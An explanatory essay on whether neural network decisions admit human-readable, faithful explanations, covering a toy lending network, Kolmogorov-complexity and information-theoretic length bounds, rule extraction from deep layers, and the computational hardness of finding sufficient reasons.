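# Human-readable explanations of neural network decisions: possible in general, or only for particular systems?

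## What the question asks

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted by an automatic procedure rather than from rules written by a programmer. Networks label photographs, score loan applications and write text, but the people who build them often cannot tell why they produced a particular output. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, disagree about how far this can be fixed. Some expect that almost any useful network has an explanation a person could follow. Others expect this only of certain networks, chiefly those designed to be explainable. Much of the disagreement depends on what they mean by "an explanation" and "in general".

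### Networks and their decisions

A network takes in a list of numbers, its *input*. For a photograph, these might be the brightness values of the pixels. For a text, each word or fragment of a word (a *token*) has its own list of numbers. The input passes through a series of *layers*, each made up of many small units. A unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by fixed factors, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum, very often replacing a negative sum with zero.

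The factors and constants are the network's *weights*. Training sets them by running the network on many examples and, after each batch, nudging every weight in the direction that would have made the outputs slightly better. After training, the weights are the same for every input, but the *activations*, which are the numbers the units produce along the way, change with each input. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a network as a function f<sub>θ</sub> from a set of inputs X to a set of outputs Y, where θ stands for all the weights.

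A *decision* is an output, or whatever someone reads off an output by a fixed rule. An image classifier scores each label, and its decision is the label with the highest score. With a language model, the network gives a probability for every possible next token, then other software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs, so "why did the chatbot turn down my request?" is a question about many decisions. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for tracing a network's computation deal with one token at a time, and summarising the computation behind a longer stretch of text is still hard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish the *model*, which is the network alone, from the *system*, which includes the software around it, and point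 out that explanations of the model may not be enough to explain the system.

### A lending decision

A network small enough to work by hand shows what an explanation can get right and wrong. Suppose a lender feeds in an applicant's income x1 and debt x2, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and the network computes

h = max(0, x2 − 2)

score = x1 − 4h

The lender approves the loan if the score is above 0. The only activation between input and output is h. For an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 3, written (3, 3), h is 1 and the score is 3 − 4 = −1, so the lender refuses.

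One explanation of the refusal is "Debt above 2 counts fourfold against income." An applicant can follow it, and it describes what the network computes. Another explanation, "Income is below the minimum of 4," sounds like something a bank would tell a customer, but the network contains no minimum income. An applicant at (3, 2) has the same income, gets h = 0 and a score of 3, and receives the loan.

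An explanation is *readable* if it is short enough, and in familiar enough terms, for a person to follow and use. It is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the network computes. It is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is true. Both explanations of the refusal are readable and plausible, but only the one about debt is faithful. A fluent but false statement about the network or its input, like the one about a minimum income, is a *confabulation*.

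A loan officer who had seen only applicants with a debt of exactly 3 would find the false explanation confirmed each time, because in that group every income below 4 ends in refusal and every income above 4 in approval. An *intervention* can show that the explanation is false. This means changing an input or an activation to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Cutting the debt from 3 to 2 turns the refusal into an approval. Setting h to 0 inside the network, with the inputs unchanged, raises the score from −1 to 3, as it should if excess debt was the cause.

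Matching the network's decisions isn't enough either. Consider the rule "take income, subtract four times debt, add 8, and approve if the result is above 0". This rule and the network agree on whether to lend to every applicant with any income. But when an applicant's debt falls from 2 to 1, the rule's score rises by 4 points, while the network's score stays the same. This difference doesn't affect those decisions until the lender raises the cut-off from 0 to 4. The network then refuses an applicant with income 3 and debt 1, whose score is 3, while the rule gives 7 and predicts a loan.

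Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a case with more at stake. Most programs that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, a second, simpler model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule like "this person will be arrested because they are black". The rule would fit the outputs but misdescribe the computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish *behavioural* faithfulness, which is agreement in outputs, from *explanatory* faithfulness, which also requires agreement with the steps inside the network. Explanatory faithfulness is faithfulness in the full sense.

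### What an explanation adds to the weights

Anyone who has a neural network's file can read every weight exactly, compute the output for any input, and change any activation. Biologists have nothing like this access to a cell. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the situation in neural networks a paradox, because complete knowledge of the parts has not brought understanding of the whole.

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) call an explanation more complete the more situations it lets someone anticipate. By this standard, a network always has a perfectly complete explanation, which is a list of all its operations and weights. For their example, the popular image classifier ResNet, the list would include about 50 million weights and about 10 billion arithmetic operations for each image. It would account for every output, but nobody could use it to say why one photograph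 got the label "chair". If only completeness mattered, the answer to the general question would be a trivial yes. The difficulty is making an explanation both complete and readable. Gilpin and colleagues hold that the most accurate explanations tend to be hard to read, and that the most readable ones tend to predict poorly.

A *complete explanation* accounts for the network's behaviour on every input in question. A *partial explanation* accounts for some decisions, or some of the causes of a decision. "The applicant's debt was too high" is a true but partial explanation of the refusal at (3, 3), because it leaves out how high is too high and how much more income would have offset the debt.

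Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the view, common in the philosophy of science, that an explanation answers a "why" question. They add that it does so by compression, using a regularity to summarize many observations in a short statement. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They also borrow three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr. For the lending network, the lowest level is the arithmetic on the weights. The next is the algorithm, which subtracts four times the excess debt from income. The highest is the network's purpose, presumably to avoid lending to people who already owe a lot. The network's file fully specifies only the lowest level, and explanations aim to describe the other two.

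A *mechanistic* explanation derives a network's behaviour from its weights and structure, while a *behavioural* explanation uses only observed inputs and outputs. Mechanistic work has two main units, features and circuits. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that stands for some property of the input or the task. In the lending network, h is a feature that stands for debt in excess of 2. A *circuit* is a part of the network, including its connections, that carries out one identifiable piece of the computation, such as the path from x2 through h to the score. The feature in this toy network has an obvious English name, but features in other networks may not. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, and they expressly allow for concepts that have no natural human description.

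### One decision, a behaviour, a whole network

A request for an explanation can be about one decision ("Why did the lender refuse this applicant?"), a *behaviour*, which is a regularity across many inputs ("Why do applicants with debts above 5 hardly ever get a loan?"), or the whole network ("How does the network decide?"). The behaviours that interest researchers can be specific. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of explaining networks, gives the example of a model that predicts camera footage and often predicts that a smiling face will appear. A sufficient explanation would show whether the model does this by predicting a person in front of the camera or by predicting that somebody will tamper with the camera. The predicted picture is the same in both cases.

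*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) gives exact definitions of local and global explanations, the two ends of the range. Given a distance measure on inputs and a radius r, a *local* explanation at an input x* is a simple model with low error on all inputs within distance r of x*. A *global* explanation is a simple model with low error over the whole region in which people mean to use the network. For example, the rule "income minus four times debt plus 8" gives the network's score exactly within a radius of 1 around the applicant (3, 3). A radius of 2 also includes the applicant (3, 1), for whom the rule gives 7 and the network gives 3, so the rule is false as a global explanation. A local explanation therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know its radius.

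Explaining one decision is sometimes harder than explaining a whole network. One standard way to explain a decision is to give the smallest set of input features that guarantees it, whatever values the other features take. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that, for neural networks, finding such a set is computationally harder for a single decision than for the network as a whole.

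### Four meanings of "in general"

In its broadest form, the claim that explanation is possible in general covers every function a network can compute. With enough units, a network can reproduce a table of answers filled in by coin tosses, and there is no reason behind those answers to report. ARC's *Competing with sampling* contains a milder case. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, only the first ten affect the output, and the output happens to be 1 for about 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. One can explain why the other 90 inputs make no difference, but the only way to explain why the figure is 49% and not 50% is to go through the 1,024 cases. ARC still wants its theory to hold for every possible setting of the weights, which is a coherent aim because it requires an explanation to capture only the structure that is there.

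A narrower claim covers every trained network. Training on real data favours weights that exploit regularities in the data, so one may hope that the resulting networks have more structure than an arbitrary function. Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their case on the argument that a network that *generalises*, meaning that it does well on inputs absent from its training, must have picked up some structure, and that explanations compress structure. But a network can also be trained on random labels, and it may then memorise them because there is nothing to generalise. A claim about every trained network must either account for such networks or exclude them.

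One can also ask whether every decision of one given network can be explained. The lending network passes, since one sentence and a cut-off cover all applicants. The demand is strict because it includes the *worst case*, the hardest input that the claim covers, and not just the inputs people usually meet. Suppose a simple model agrees with a network on 90% of inputs. Rudin objects that a tenth of its explanations are then wrong, and someone who receives an explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

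The most modest claim is that most decisions in practice can be explained, and by that standard the 90% model might count as a success. That depends on which inputs make up "practice" and how close a match is required. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's claim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They extend it to the choice of measure, because someone who wants a guarantee of safety and someone who wants a rough way to steer the network need different things from an explanation.

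Evidence for or against one of these claims often doesn't affect the others. A single contrived network can refute the claim about all functions, but that may not matter to someone who cares only about trained networks. Good explanations for 95% of ordinary loan applications support the claim about practice, but they offer little protection against a fraudster who looks for the other 5%. ARC similarly says of its own programme that methods that find explanations in practice would be worth having even if they fail in the worst case.

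### Existing, findable, readable, usable

An explanation can exist without anyone being able to find it. In the circuit with 100 inputs, "only the first ten matter" is a very short explanation of why the rest have no effect. If the other 90 connect to nothing, you can see this from the wiring. If they connect to much of the circuit but their effects cancel out for complicated reasons, the explanation is still true, but checking it by brute force would mean running through 2<sup>100</sup> inputs, about 10<sup>30</sup>. ARC's main conjecture comes in two versions for this reason. In the first, an adequate explanation exists for any setting of the weights. In the second, an algorithm can also find it in roughly the computing time that training took. ARC concedes that the first version is of little direct use.

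An explanation of a neural network may be meant for a person or for an algorithm. Suppose a program labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a million, independently of the others. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10<sup>−18</sup>. Estimating it by running the network on random inputs would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the chance of each separately, with about 3 million runs in all. A person can understand this explanation. ARC expects most of the structure in real networks to be far too complicated for a person to understand, and it has in mind explanations in a formal language, possibly as large as the network itself, that an algorithm would use to produce such estimates.

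ARC considers the hope that an explanation of one behaviour of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, might need no more numbers than the model's 175 billion weights. No person could read such an explanation, but a computer might search for it while the network trains. ARC regards an explanation that people can understand as a much higher bar than any explanation at all. One can therefore consistently think that every trained network has an explanation a machine could use and that few have one a person could read.

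### The two answers

Most people who believe that readable explanations are possible in general are mechanistic interpretability researchers. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field's working assumptions are that activations encode features, that layers combine these features in circuits, and that the circuits together carry out algorithms that people can understand at some level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this belief as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable intelligence, and its weak form that they can understand most of it. They do not argue that the conjecture is true, and they doubt that any one algorithm could find the best explanation for all networks, data and purposes. ARC also seeks general explanations, but does not require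 that humans be able to read them.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of the other answer, that people should, at least where the stakes are high, use models that are *interpretable by design*, meaning built or trained so that anyone can read their computation directly. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, reports that very small models do about as well as complicated ones on most noisy tabular data, such as medical or criminal records, but grants that very complex networks dominate in vision and language. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) still applies the design approach to language, with a model called Steerling that has a vocabulary of more than 100,000 concepts built into it.

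## How long a complete explanation must be

An explanation has to be short enough to read, and mathematicians can sometimes prove a minimum length for a complete one. For arbitrary functions, their results leave little doubt that a complete explanation is generally too long to read. For the networks that people train and use, the results are weaker and depend on how much an explanation may leave out and what its reader already knows.

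### Counting functions and descriptions

A function that takes n bits and outputs yes or no has 2<sup>n</sup> possible inputs. Either output is possible for each input, so there are 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> such functions. With n = 3, there are 8 inputs and 256 functions. A description in English, algebra or computer code can be written as a string of bits, and there are fewer than 2<sup>k</sup> strings shorter than k bits. Two different functions cannot share a complete description, so fewer than 2<sup>k</sup> functions have one shorter than k bits, whatever the language.

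For n = 30, a table that lists the answer to every input takes 2<sup>30</sup> bits, or 128 MiB. Fewer than 2<sup>2<sup>30</sup> − 10</sup> descriptions are more than 10 bits shorter than that, so they can cover fewer than one in 1,024 of these functions. For the rest, over 99.9%, the table is about as short as a complete explanation can be. An explanation of that length in English text, at 7 bits a character, would take about 153 million characters.

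Even an explanation that is allowed some mistakes usually has to be long. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that for nearly every such function, any explanation of up to about 0.18 × 2<sup>n</sup> bits (23 MiB when n = 30) gives the wrong answer on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao states the result for all lengths up to almost 2<sup>n</sup> bits, but that cannot be right, because a table with the correct answers for 60% of the inputs and "no" for all the others is wrong only about 20% of the time.

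### Kolmogorov complexity

The length of the shortest complete description of a function f is called its *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(f). It is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes f on some fixed general-purpose computer. For a string, it is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints the string. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters but a very low complexity, because one line of code prints it.

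The choice of programming language changes K(f) by at most a constant. Anyone can run a program written in one language on a machine meant for another by putting an interpreter in front of it, and the constant is the interpreter's length. No algorithm can compute K(f) in general. A short program for f gives an upper bound on K(f), but failing to find one after a long search proves very little.

Rao defines an explanation of f as another function g that approximates f, and counts g as understandable to people if its complexity K(g) is below some threshold k. If g is simpler than f by more than a small constant, the two must disagree on at least one input, because otherwise the program for g would also compute f, and f would be simpler than we supposed. A perfect explanation therefore needs at least K(f) bits, up to that constant.

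### Why trained networks are different

The counting argument concerns typical functions, and no network in use computes one. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so a table of yes/no answers for all such images would have 2<sup>784</sup> entries. A network that classifies them might have 100,000 weights of 16 bits each. Its file of 1.6 million bits completely describes the function it computes, so that function is one of the extremely rare ones with a short description. Counting sets no lower limit on the length of an explanation for any particular function of this kind, so the shortest one could be a sentence or nearly as long as the file.

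There is some evidence that networks compute simple functions more often than a random choice among all functions would. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied functions that give a one-bit answer to a 7-bit input, of which there are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. They gave a network with 10 layers of 40 units random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They approximated each function's Kolmogorov complexity by how well a standard compression method shrank its table of 128 answers. The probability of getting a particular function fell exponentially as its complexity rose, roughly fast enough to cancel the exponential growth in the number of functions with that complexity. The random networks therefore produced simple functions about as often as complex ones, although nearly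 all functions are complex.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on half of the 128 inputs. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit any such half perfectly, and picking one of them at random does no better than chance on the other half. The trained networks did far better when the target function was simple. Starting from more widely scattered weights weakened their bias toward simplicity, and they learned needlessly complicated functions and made more mistakes. Every network did badly on very complex targets. These networks are tiny, but the pattern suggests that training finds a simple function when one fits the data.

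A theorem in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) points the same way. It concerns transformers, the type of network behind language models, that apply the same layer repeatedly and store weights at a fixed precision. Measured in units of the smallest permitted weight, the least total weight needed to compute f approaches K(f) / log<sub>2</sub> K(f) as f gets more complex. A function whose shortest program has a million bits thus needs a total weight of roughly 50,000 units. Most training procedures penalize large weights, and one that found the best trade-off between fit and small weights would come close to finding the shortest program. But the theorem covers only that optimum, and ordinary training may stop well short of it, with a network whose description is much longer than necessary.

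None of this makes a network simple if its task is complicated. Conversation and drawing probably are.

### Four conditions that cannot hold together

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) derives a lower limit on the length of an explanation from the difficulty of the task. The limit is an inequality involving three quantities, and it applies to a network that receives an input x and gives each possible output y a probability Q(y|x).

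- The *surprise*, −log<sub>2</sub> Q(y|x), where y is the correct output. It is 0 if the network was certain of the correct output, and 10 bits if the network gave it a probability of 1 in 1,024. Researchers also call it the logarithm of the perplexity.
- The length of the explanation in bits, L|e|, where |e| is the number of characters and L the number of bits per character.
- The conditional complexity C(y|x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x.

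Suzuki and Wang call an explanation *completely faithful* if a fixed program, the interpretation function, can compute from it the probability of every output to any desired precision. The explanation need only cover the input x. They prove that for every network, input and output,

−log<sub>2</sub> Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log<sub>2</sub>(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where c is a constant, in fact a negative one, that does not depend on the network, the input or the output. The same holds for averages: expected surprise plus expected explanation length is at least the expected complexity of the correct output, up to the logarithmic term and the constant.

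The proof uses the explanation to compress the output y. The explanation gives the probability of every output, so a program can divide a line of length 1 among the outputs, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. Any binary fraction that falls within y's stretch identifies y. Picking out a stretch of length 1/1,024 takes about 10 bits, and in general the number of bits is at most the surprise plus 4. A decoder with the same explanation can rebuild the line and read off y. Together, the interpretation function, the explanation, a marker for where the explanation ends (which adds the logarithmic term) and the binary fraction form a program that prints y when given x, so their total length is at least C(y|x). Moving the fixed parts into c gives the inequality.

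If the correct outputs are complex and the network does well, C(y|x) is large and the surprise is small, so the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. People will rarely give up good performance or readable explanations, and they cannot change the environment, so Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness. They want regulators to assume that explanations of AI will always be incomplete.

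### The bound in numbers

A text answer of 500 characters, written at 7 bits a character, has 3,500 bits, so its complexity can hardly be more than that. In the most demanding case, the answer has no pattern and the network is certain of it. The inequality, leaving out c, then requires an explanation of about 497 characters, which is no longer than the answer itself. English is very predictable, so suppose instead that the shortest program that produces the answer has 1,000 bits and that the network gives the answer a probability of 2<sup>−600</sup>. The surprise accounts for 600 bits, and a 55-character explanation would cover the remaining 400.

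The constant c weakens the bound further. In Suzuki and Wang's proof, it includes three times the length of the interpretation function, so a function of 150 bytes would cancel the requirement even in the most demanding case. A tighter proof could count that length only once, but a function of about 440 bytes would then be enough, and a program that can read English prose and compute probabilities from it would surely be much longer. So for a single short answer, the inequality doesn't rule out any explanation that anyone would want.

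An image takes far more bits, 6.3 million at 512 by 512 pixels and 24 bits a pixel. If its shortest program has 3 million bits, only one image is correct, and the network always produces it, then a complete explanation needs about 430,000 characters, the length of a novel that takes more than five hours to read. But someone who asks an image generator for a cat on a sofa would accept any of an enormous number of images, and a good generator spreads its probability over them. The surprise at any one of them is then nearly as large as its complexity, so the explanation has to supply few or no bits.

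Suzuki and Wang anticipate this objection and answer it with an example in which the only correct output is one long, patternless string, so the surprise can be zero while the complexity is arbitrarily large. This proves that the bound can be strong, but not that it is strong for the images people ask for, and nobody can compute the complexity of a real environment to find out. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that language has no short program, on the grounds that no program wrote acceptable text before large language models.

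The inequality also applies to many questions at once, because a list of questions can count as one input and the list of answers as one output, and the bound is then stronger. Suppose a million quiz questions each have a 20-bit answer that nobody could work out from the question or from the other answers. If a network answers them all correctly and with confidence, one explanation that covers all of them needs about 20 million bits, or 36 hours of reading. The constant counts only once for the whole batch, so for an ordinary programming language, whose interpreter might take a few thousand bytes, it is too small to cancel the bound. A network that knows a great many unrelated facts therefore has no short complete explanation in such a language.

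### Local explanations and the law

Rao's theorems allow for error, which makes them more relevant to the explanations people use. The theorem on local and global explanations assumes that the network's output is a number that changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. It also assumes that an explanation is good enough if it is within δ of the network's output everywhere in the region it covers.

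For a global explanation, Rao divides the input space, a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, into small cubes and lists the network's output at the centre of each. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, two inputs require 64 small cubes and ten inputs require about 10<sup>12</sup>. This method always works, but a particular network may need far less. For example, a network that simply returns the first of its ten inputs meets the premises and has a one-line explanation. Rao also offers a lower limit on length for all such functions, but this network is a counterexample to it. Even where the limit holds, it is only about 33 bits in the ten-input case, ignoring constants. Some functions do need about one bit per cube, such as one with a small bump in some cubes and not in others, in no particular pattern.

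Real data may need fewer pieces. If it lies on or near a surface of lower dimension, Rao's method needs only enough pieces to cover that surface. For data with 1,000 dimensions that lies on a 10-dimensional surface, the exponent drops from 1,000 to 10. With an error of 0.1, that is still 10<sup>10</sup> pieces, before constant factors.

Rao argues that the length of a local explanation with radius r grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, regardless of the number of dimensions. The argument is sound when r is at most δ/L, because the network's output changes so little within that distance that a single number describes it. For a larger r, Rao divides the region into many small balls and has a program return the right value for each, but doesn't count the bits needed to store those values, so the result covers only very small neighbourhoods. In the lending network from the previous section,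 L is about 4.1, so with a tolerance of half a point the explanation "the score is about −1" holds for applicants within about $1,200 of the one at (3, 3). This explanation is short and accurate, but it gives the applicant no reason for the refusal.

At a given length, the best local explanation is on average at least as accurate as the best global one, because the global one can also serve as a local one. This is consistent with the earlier result that minimal sets of features can be harder to find for one decision than for a whole network, because that result is about search time.

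Rao then draws a conclusion for regulators, that no framework can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. The argument has these steps:

1. If capabilities are unrestricted, developers may deploy networks of any complexity.
2. People can understand explanations only up to some complexity k.
3. For a network well above k, every understandable explanation disagrees with it on at least one input.
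4. The error is therefore at least the smallest possible gap between a correct output and a wrong one, and for complex enough networks this is no longer negligible.

The first three steps are reasonable, but the fourth does not work. The smallest gap between two outputs depends on the kind of output the network has, not on how complex the network is. If outputs can vary continuously, the gap is zero. If they are yes or no, one wrong input out of 10<sup>30</sup> counts as the maximum error, but only because Rao uses the worst case there. A network could follow a readable rule on all 100-bit inputs except a million scattered ones. Describing the exceptions takes about 80 million bits, so the network is much too complex for anyone to understand completely. Yet the readable rule is wrong on fewer than one input in 10<sup>24</sup>. Whether that error is negligible depends on whether an adversary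 can find the exceptions.

Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may be contradictory, since it requires transparency that lets users interpret a high-risk system's output without loss of accuracy. But by Rao's account the article requires "sufficient" transparency, which is not the same as an error-free explanation. A rule on explanations should state how complex they may be, how much error is acceptable, and for which purpose. Lawmakers who insist on explanations that are both simple and nearly error-free can still restrict deployment to simple models, as Rudin urges for high-stakes decisions.

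### Does the demand make sense?

Complete faithfulness in Suzuki and Wang's sense is stricter than most readers need. It requires the exact probability of every output, including extremely unlikely ones, so an explanation must account for every effect of rounding in the weights. Their theorem does not apply to an explanation that gets each probability right to within 1%, and they leave such approximate explanations to future work. Some people will also want to explain only the behaviour they care about.

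The demand is also too weak in one way, because an explanation can meet it without giving a reason. For the applicant at (3, 3), "refuse, with probability 1" is completely faithful by their definition because it gives the probability of every output for that input, but it doesn't explain why the applicant is refused. An explanation that does give reasons may have to be longer than the minimum. Suzuki and Wang note that the theorem also applies to explanations of the network's internals if its activations are treated as part of its output, but a list of activations isn't a reason either.

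A complete explanation can be much shorter if it may refer to things the reader can look up. If the quiz network's answers all come from a standard encyclopedia, "it gives the encyclopedia's answer" is complete. In the theorem, the encyclopedia then becomes part of the interpretation function and loosens the bound by its whole length. Musat describes a related proposal to measure the length of a program given all the information already available. This seems right for explanations, since every explanation relies on what its reader knows. If the network departs from the encyclopedia on 1% of the million questions, a complete explanation has to list 10,000 exceptions. At about 20 bits to identify each question and 20 for the answer, the list takes 400,000 bits, or 43 minutes of reading instead of 36 hours. There has to be some limit on what an explanation may refer to, because if the reader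 could look up the network's own weights, "it does what this file computes" would count as a short explanation of any network.

Suzuki and Wang use shortness in place of readability because it is easier to define. Their argument requires only that a readable explanation be short, since ruling out short explanations then rules out readable ones. They support this requirement with reading speed. A person reading 238 words a minute, day and night, gets through about 4 billion bits a year, whereas a small language model with a billion 16-bit weights has 16 billion. They also address the objection that a long text may be easy to read if it is repetitive, replying that such a text has a short equivalent, like the line of code that prints "01" a million times.

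The reply is sound but limited. Accountants can use a tax code to explain a particular bill without reading the code from beginning to end. Similarly, someone who wants to know why the quiz network gave one answer needs only one line from the 36 hours of reading. Total length matters much more to someone who has to be sure that no line is dangerous.

A short text also isn't necessarily easy to understand. Suzuki and Wang cite the record for reciting digits of pi, 70,000 digits or about 233,000 bits, as a measure of human memory. A program of a few lines prints the same digits, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, but that didn't help the person who memorized them. Low complexity guarantees that a short description exists, but a person may still have to do a lot of work to learn anything from it.

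### Rules from deep layers

Researchers who tried to turn networks into rules ran into the trade-off between length and accuracy well before these theorems. From the early 1990s they often used *M-of-N rules*, under which a unit is active if at least M of N listed conditions hold. These rules resemble the unit's own computation, which adds up evidence and compares the total with a threshold. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) measured how well such rules could describe each layer of several image classifiers in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*.

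For each unit, they turned the activations that feed into it into yes/no conditions, such as "this activation is above 0.3", and searched for the rule with the best balance of error and complexity. To measure complexity, they wrote the rule out in full and counted its terms. For example, "at least 2 of A, B and C" becomes "A and B, or A and C, or B and C", which has six terms, counting repeats. They then took the logarithm of this count and scaled it so that the longest possible rule scores 1. By varying the penalty on complexity, they could measure how much accuracy was lost as the rules got shorter.

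Odense and d'Avila Garcez found short, accurate rules for the last layer of most of the networks. On handwritten digits, rules with a complexity of 0.06 matched that layer 98.7% of the time, and rules of the same complexity did about as well on a set of clothing images. Earlier layers were much harder to describe. In the third layer of the digit classifiers, no rules were both accurate and short, and the error stayed high even with rules of any length. They think this is because many inputs to these units each have too little effect to be included in a rule, but together have a large effect. In one network, whose first three layers had learned by reconstructing images without labels, even the last layer had no accurate rule of any complexity. They concluded that extracting rules may be impossible as a general method, though useful for some parts of a network.

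This is decent evidence against one kind of explanation on small networks. The rules treat each activation as on or off and refer only to single units, so they have no term for a feature spread over many units. The search also took a shortcut by considering inputs only in order of the size of their weights. On small networks, it came within about three percentage points of a method that searches exhaustively for the best rules, at similar complexity. The exhaustive method ran out of memory on a network with 25 hidden units.

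## The cost of finding an explanation

An explanation can be short and still take too long to find. Theorists have studied this mostly with *sufficient reasons*, which are sets of input values that guarantee a decision whatever the other inputs are. In the lending network, an income of zero is a sufficient reason for a refusal, because the score can then never rise above 0. At (3, 3), only the two inputs together guarantee the refusal, because raising the income to 5 or lowering the debt to 2 would bring approval. All the inputs together guarantee any decision, so the useful task is to find the smallest set that does.

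### Trying every set

A form with 40 yes/no questions has 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, sets of answers that might be the reason for a decision. A computer that checks a million sets a second would take about 13 days to check them all. With 60 questions, it would take about 36,000 years.

A million checks a second is also optimistic, because each check has to run the network on every combination of the answers outside the set. If the set contains 20 of the 40 answers, the other 20 can vary in about a million ways, so that one check takes about a million runs. Checking every set takes 3<sup>40</sup> runs, because each answer is either in the set, outside it and "yes", or outside it and "no". At a million runs a second, this takes about 385,000 years.

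Some models can be explained without a search. Suppose a lender gives 5 points for a job, 3 for owning a home, 2 for a clean payment record and 1 for a long stay at one address, and approves anyone with at least 5 points. If an applicant has all four, ranking them by points shows that the job alone guarantees approval. Barceló, Monet and colleagues prove in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) that this ranking method finds a smallest sufficient reason, meaning a smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision, for every *perceptron*, a network that only adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold.

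A common shortcut for other models is to start with all the inputs and drop each one in turn if the decision is still guaranteed without it. For this applicant, the job can be dropped first, because the other answers still give 6 points. The home and the payment record must then stay, and the address can be dropped. This leaves "owns a home and has a clean record", which is a true reason but twice as long as "has a job". Researchers call such a set *subset-minimal* because no input can be dropped from it, though it may not be the smallest set.

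### What "hard" means

Computer scientists call a problem easy if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size n, such as n<sup>2</sup>. These problems make up the class P. The class NP contains the yes/no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. The standard example is *3-SAT*, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition looks like "A or B or not C". A computer can quickly check a proposed choice, but may take very long to find one that works.

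A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. If P and NP differ, as nearly all theorists believe but nobody has proved, no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

When a proposed sufficient reason is wrong, a single input that agrees with it but gets another decision is enough to show this. Checking a sufficient reason therefore has quick evidence for a "no" answer, whereas 3-SAT has it for a "yes". Problems with quick evidence for "no" form the class coNP. Finding the smallest sufficient reason combines the two difficulties, because it requires determining whether there is a small set for which *all* completions give the same decision. This puts it in a class called Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>, whose hardest problems, theorists believe, would remain hard even for a machine that answered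 any NP question instantly. The class #P covers counting problems, such as how many completions lead to approval.

Accepting a reason that is a little longer than necessary does not always make the search fast. Some problems are *inapproximable*, which means that no fast method can guarantee an answer within a given factor of the best one.

Barceló and colleagues classified four questions about a single decision, for models with yes/no inputs:

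| Question | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Networks with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs flip the decision? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Does this set of inputs guarantee the decision? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | easy | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
| How many completions of a partial input does the model accept? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

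The results for networks follow from their ability to compute logical formulas. If x and y are each 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) is a NOT, and one that computes max(0, x + y − 1) is an AND. Enough of these units can turn any 3-SAT formula into a network that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs satisfy the formula. Suppose the network outputs 0 for some input, and the proposed explanation is that it outputs 0 for every input. This explanation is true only if the formula has no solution, so a fast way to check such explanations for all networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The construction needs only a small, fixed number of layers.

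The table's ranking doesn't match readability very well. A person can follow a small decision tree, but finding the shortest reason for its decisions is NP-complete, while the same task is computationally easy for a perceptron with thousands of weights. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking depends on which question is asked about the model, and they don't define interpretability as computational complexity.

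### Asking for less, or for something more sensible

Readers often don't need an absolute guarantee. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) examines a looser one, in which the chosen inputs need only make the decision hold with probability at least δ. For single decisions, this doesn't make the search easier, partly because adding a true fact can lower the probability. Suppose a lender approves everyone except people who have debts and no job, and all four combinations are equally common. For an applicant with debts and a job, the chance of approval is 3/4 when we know nothing, 1/2 when we know about the debts, and 1 when we also know about the job. A search that drops one input at a time can therefore stop too early, because the next set it tries fails even though a smaller one would work.

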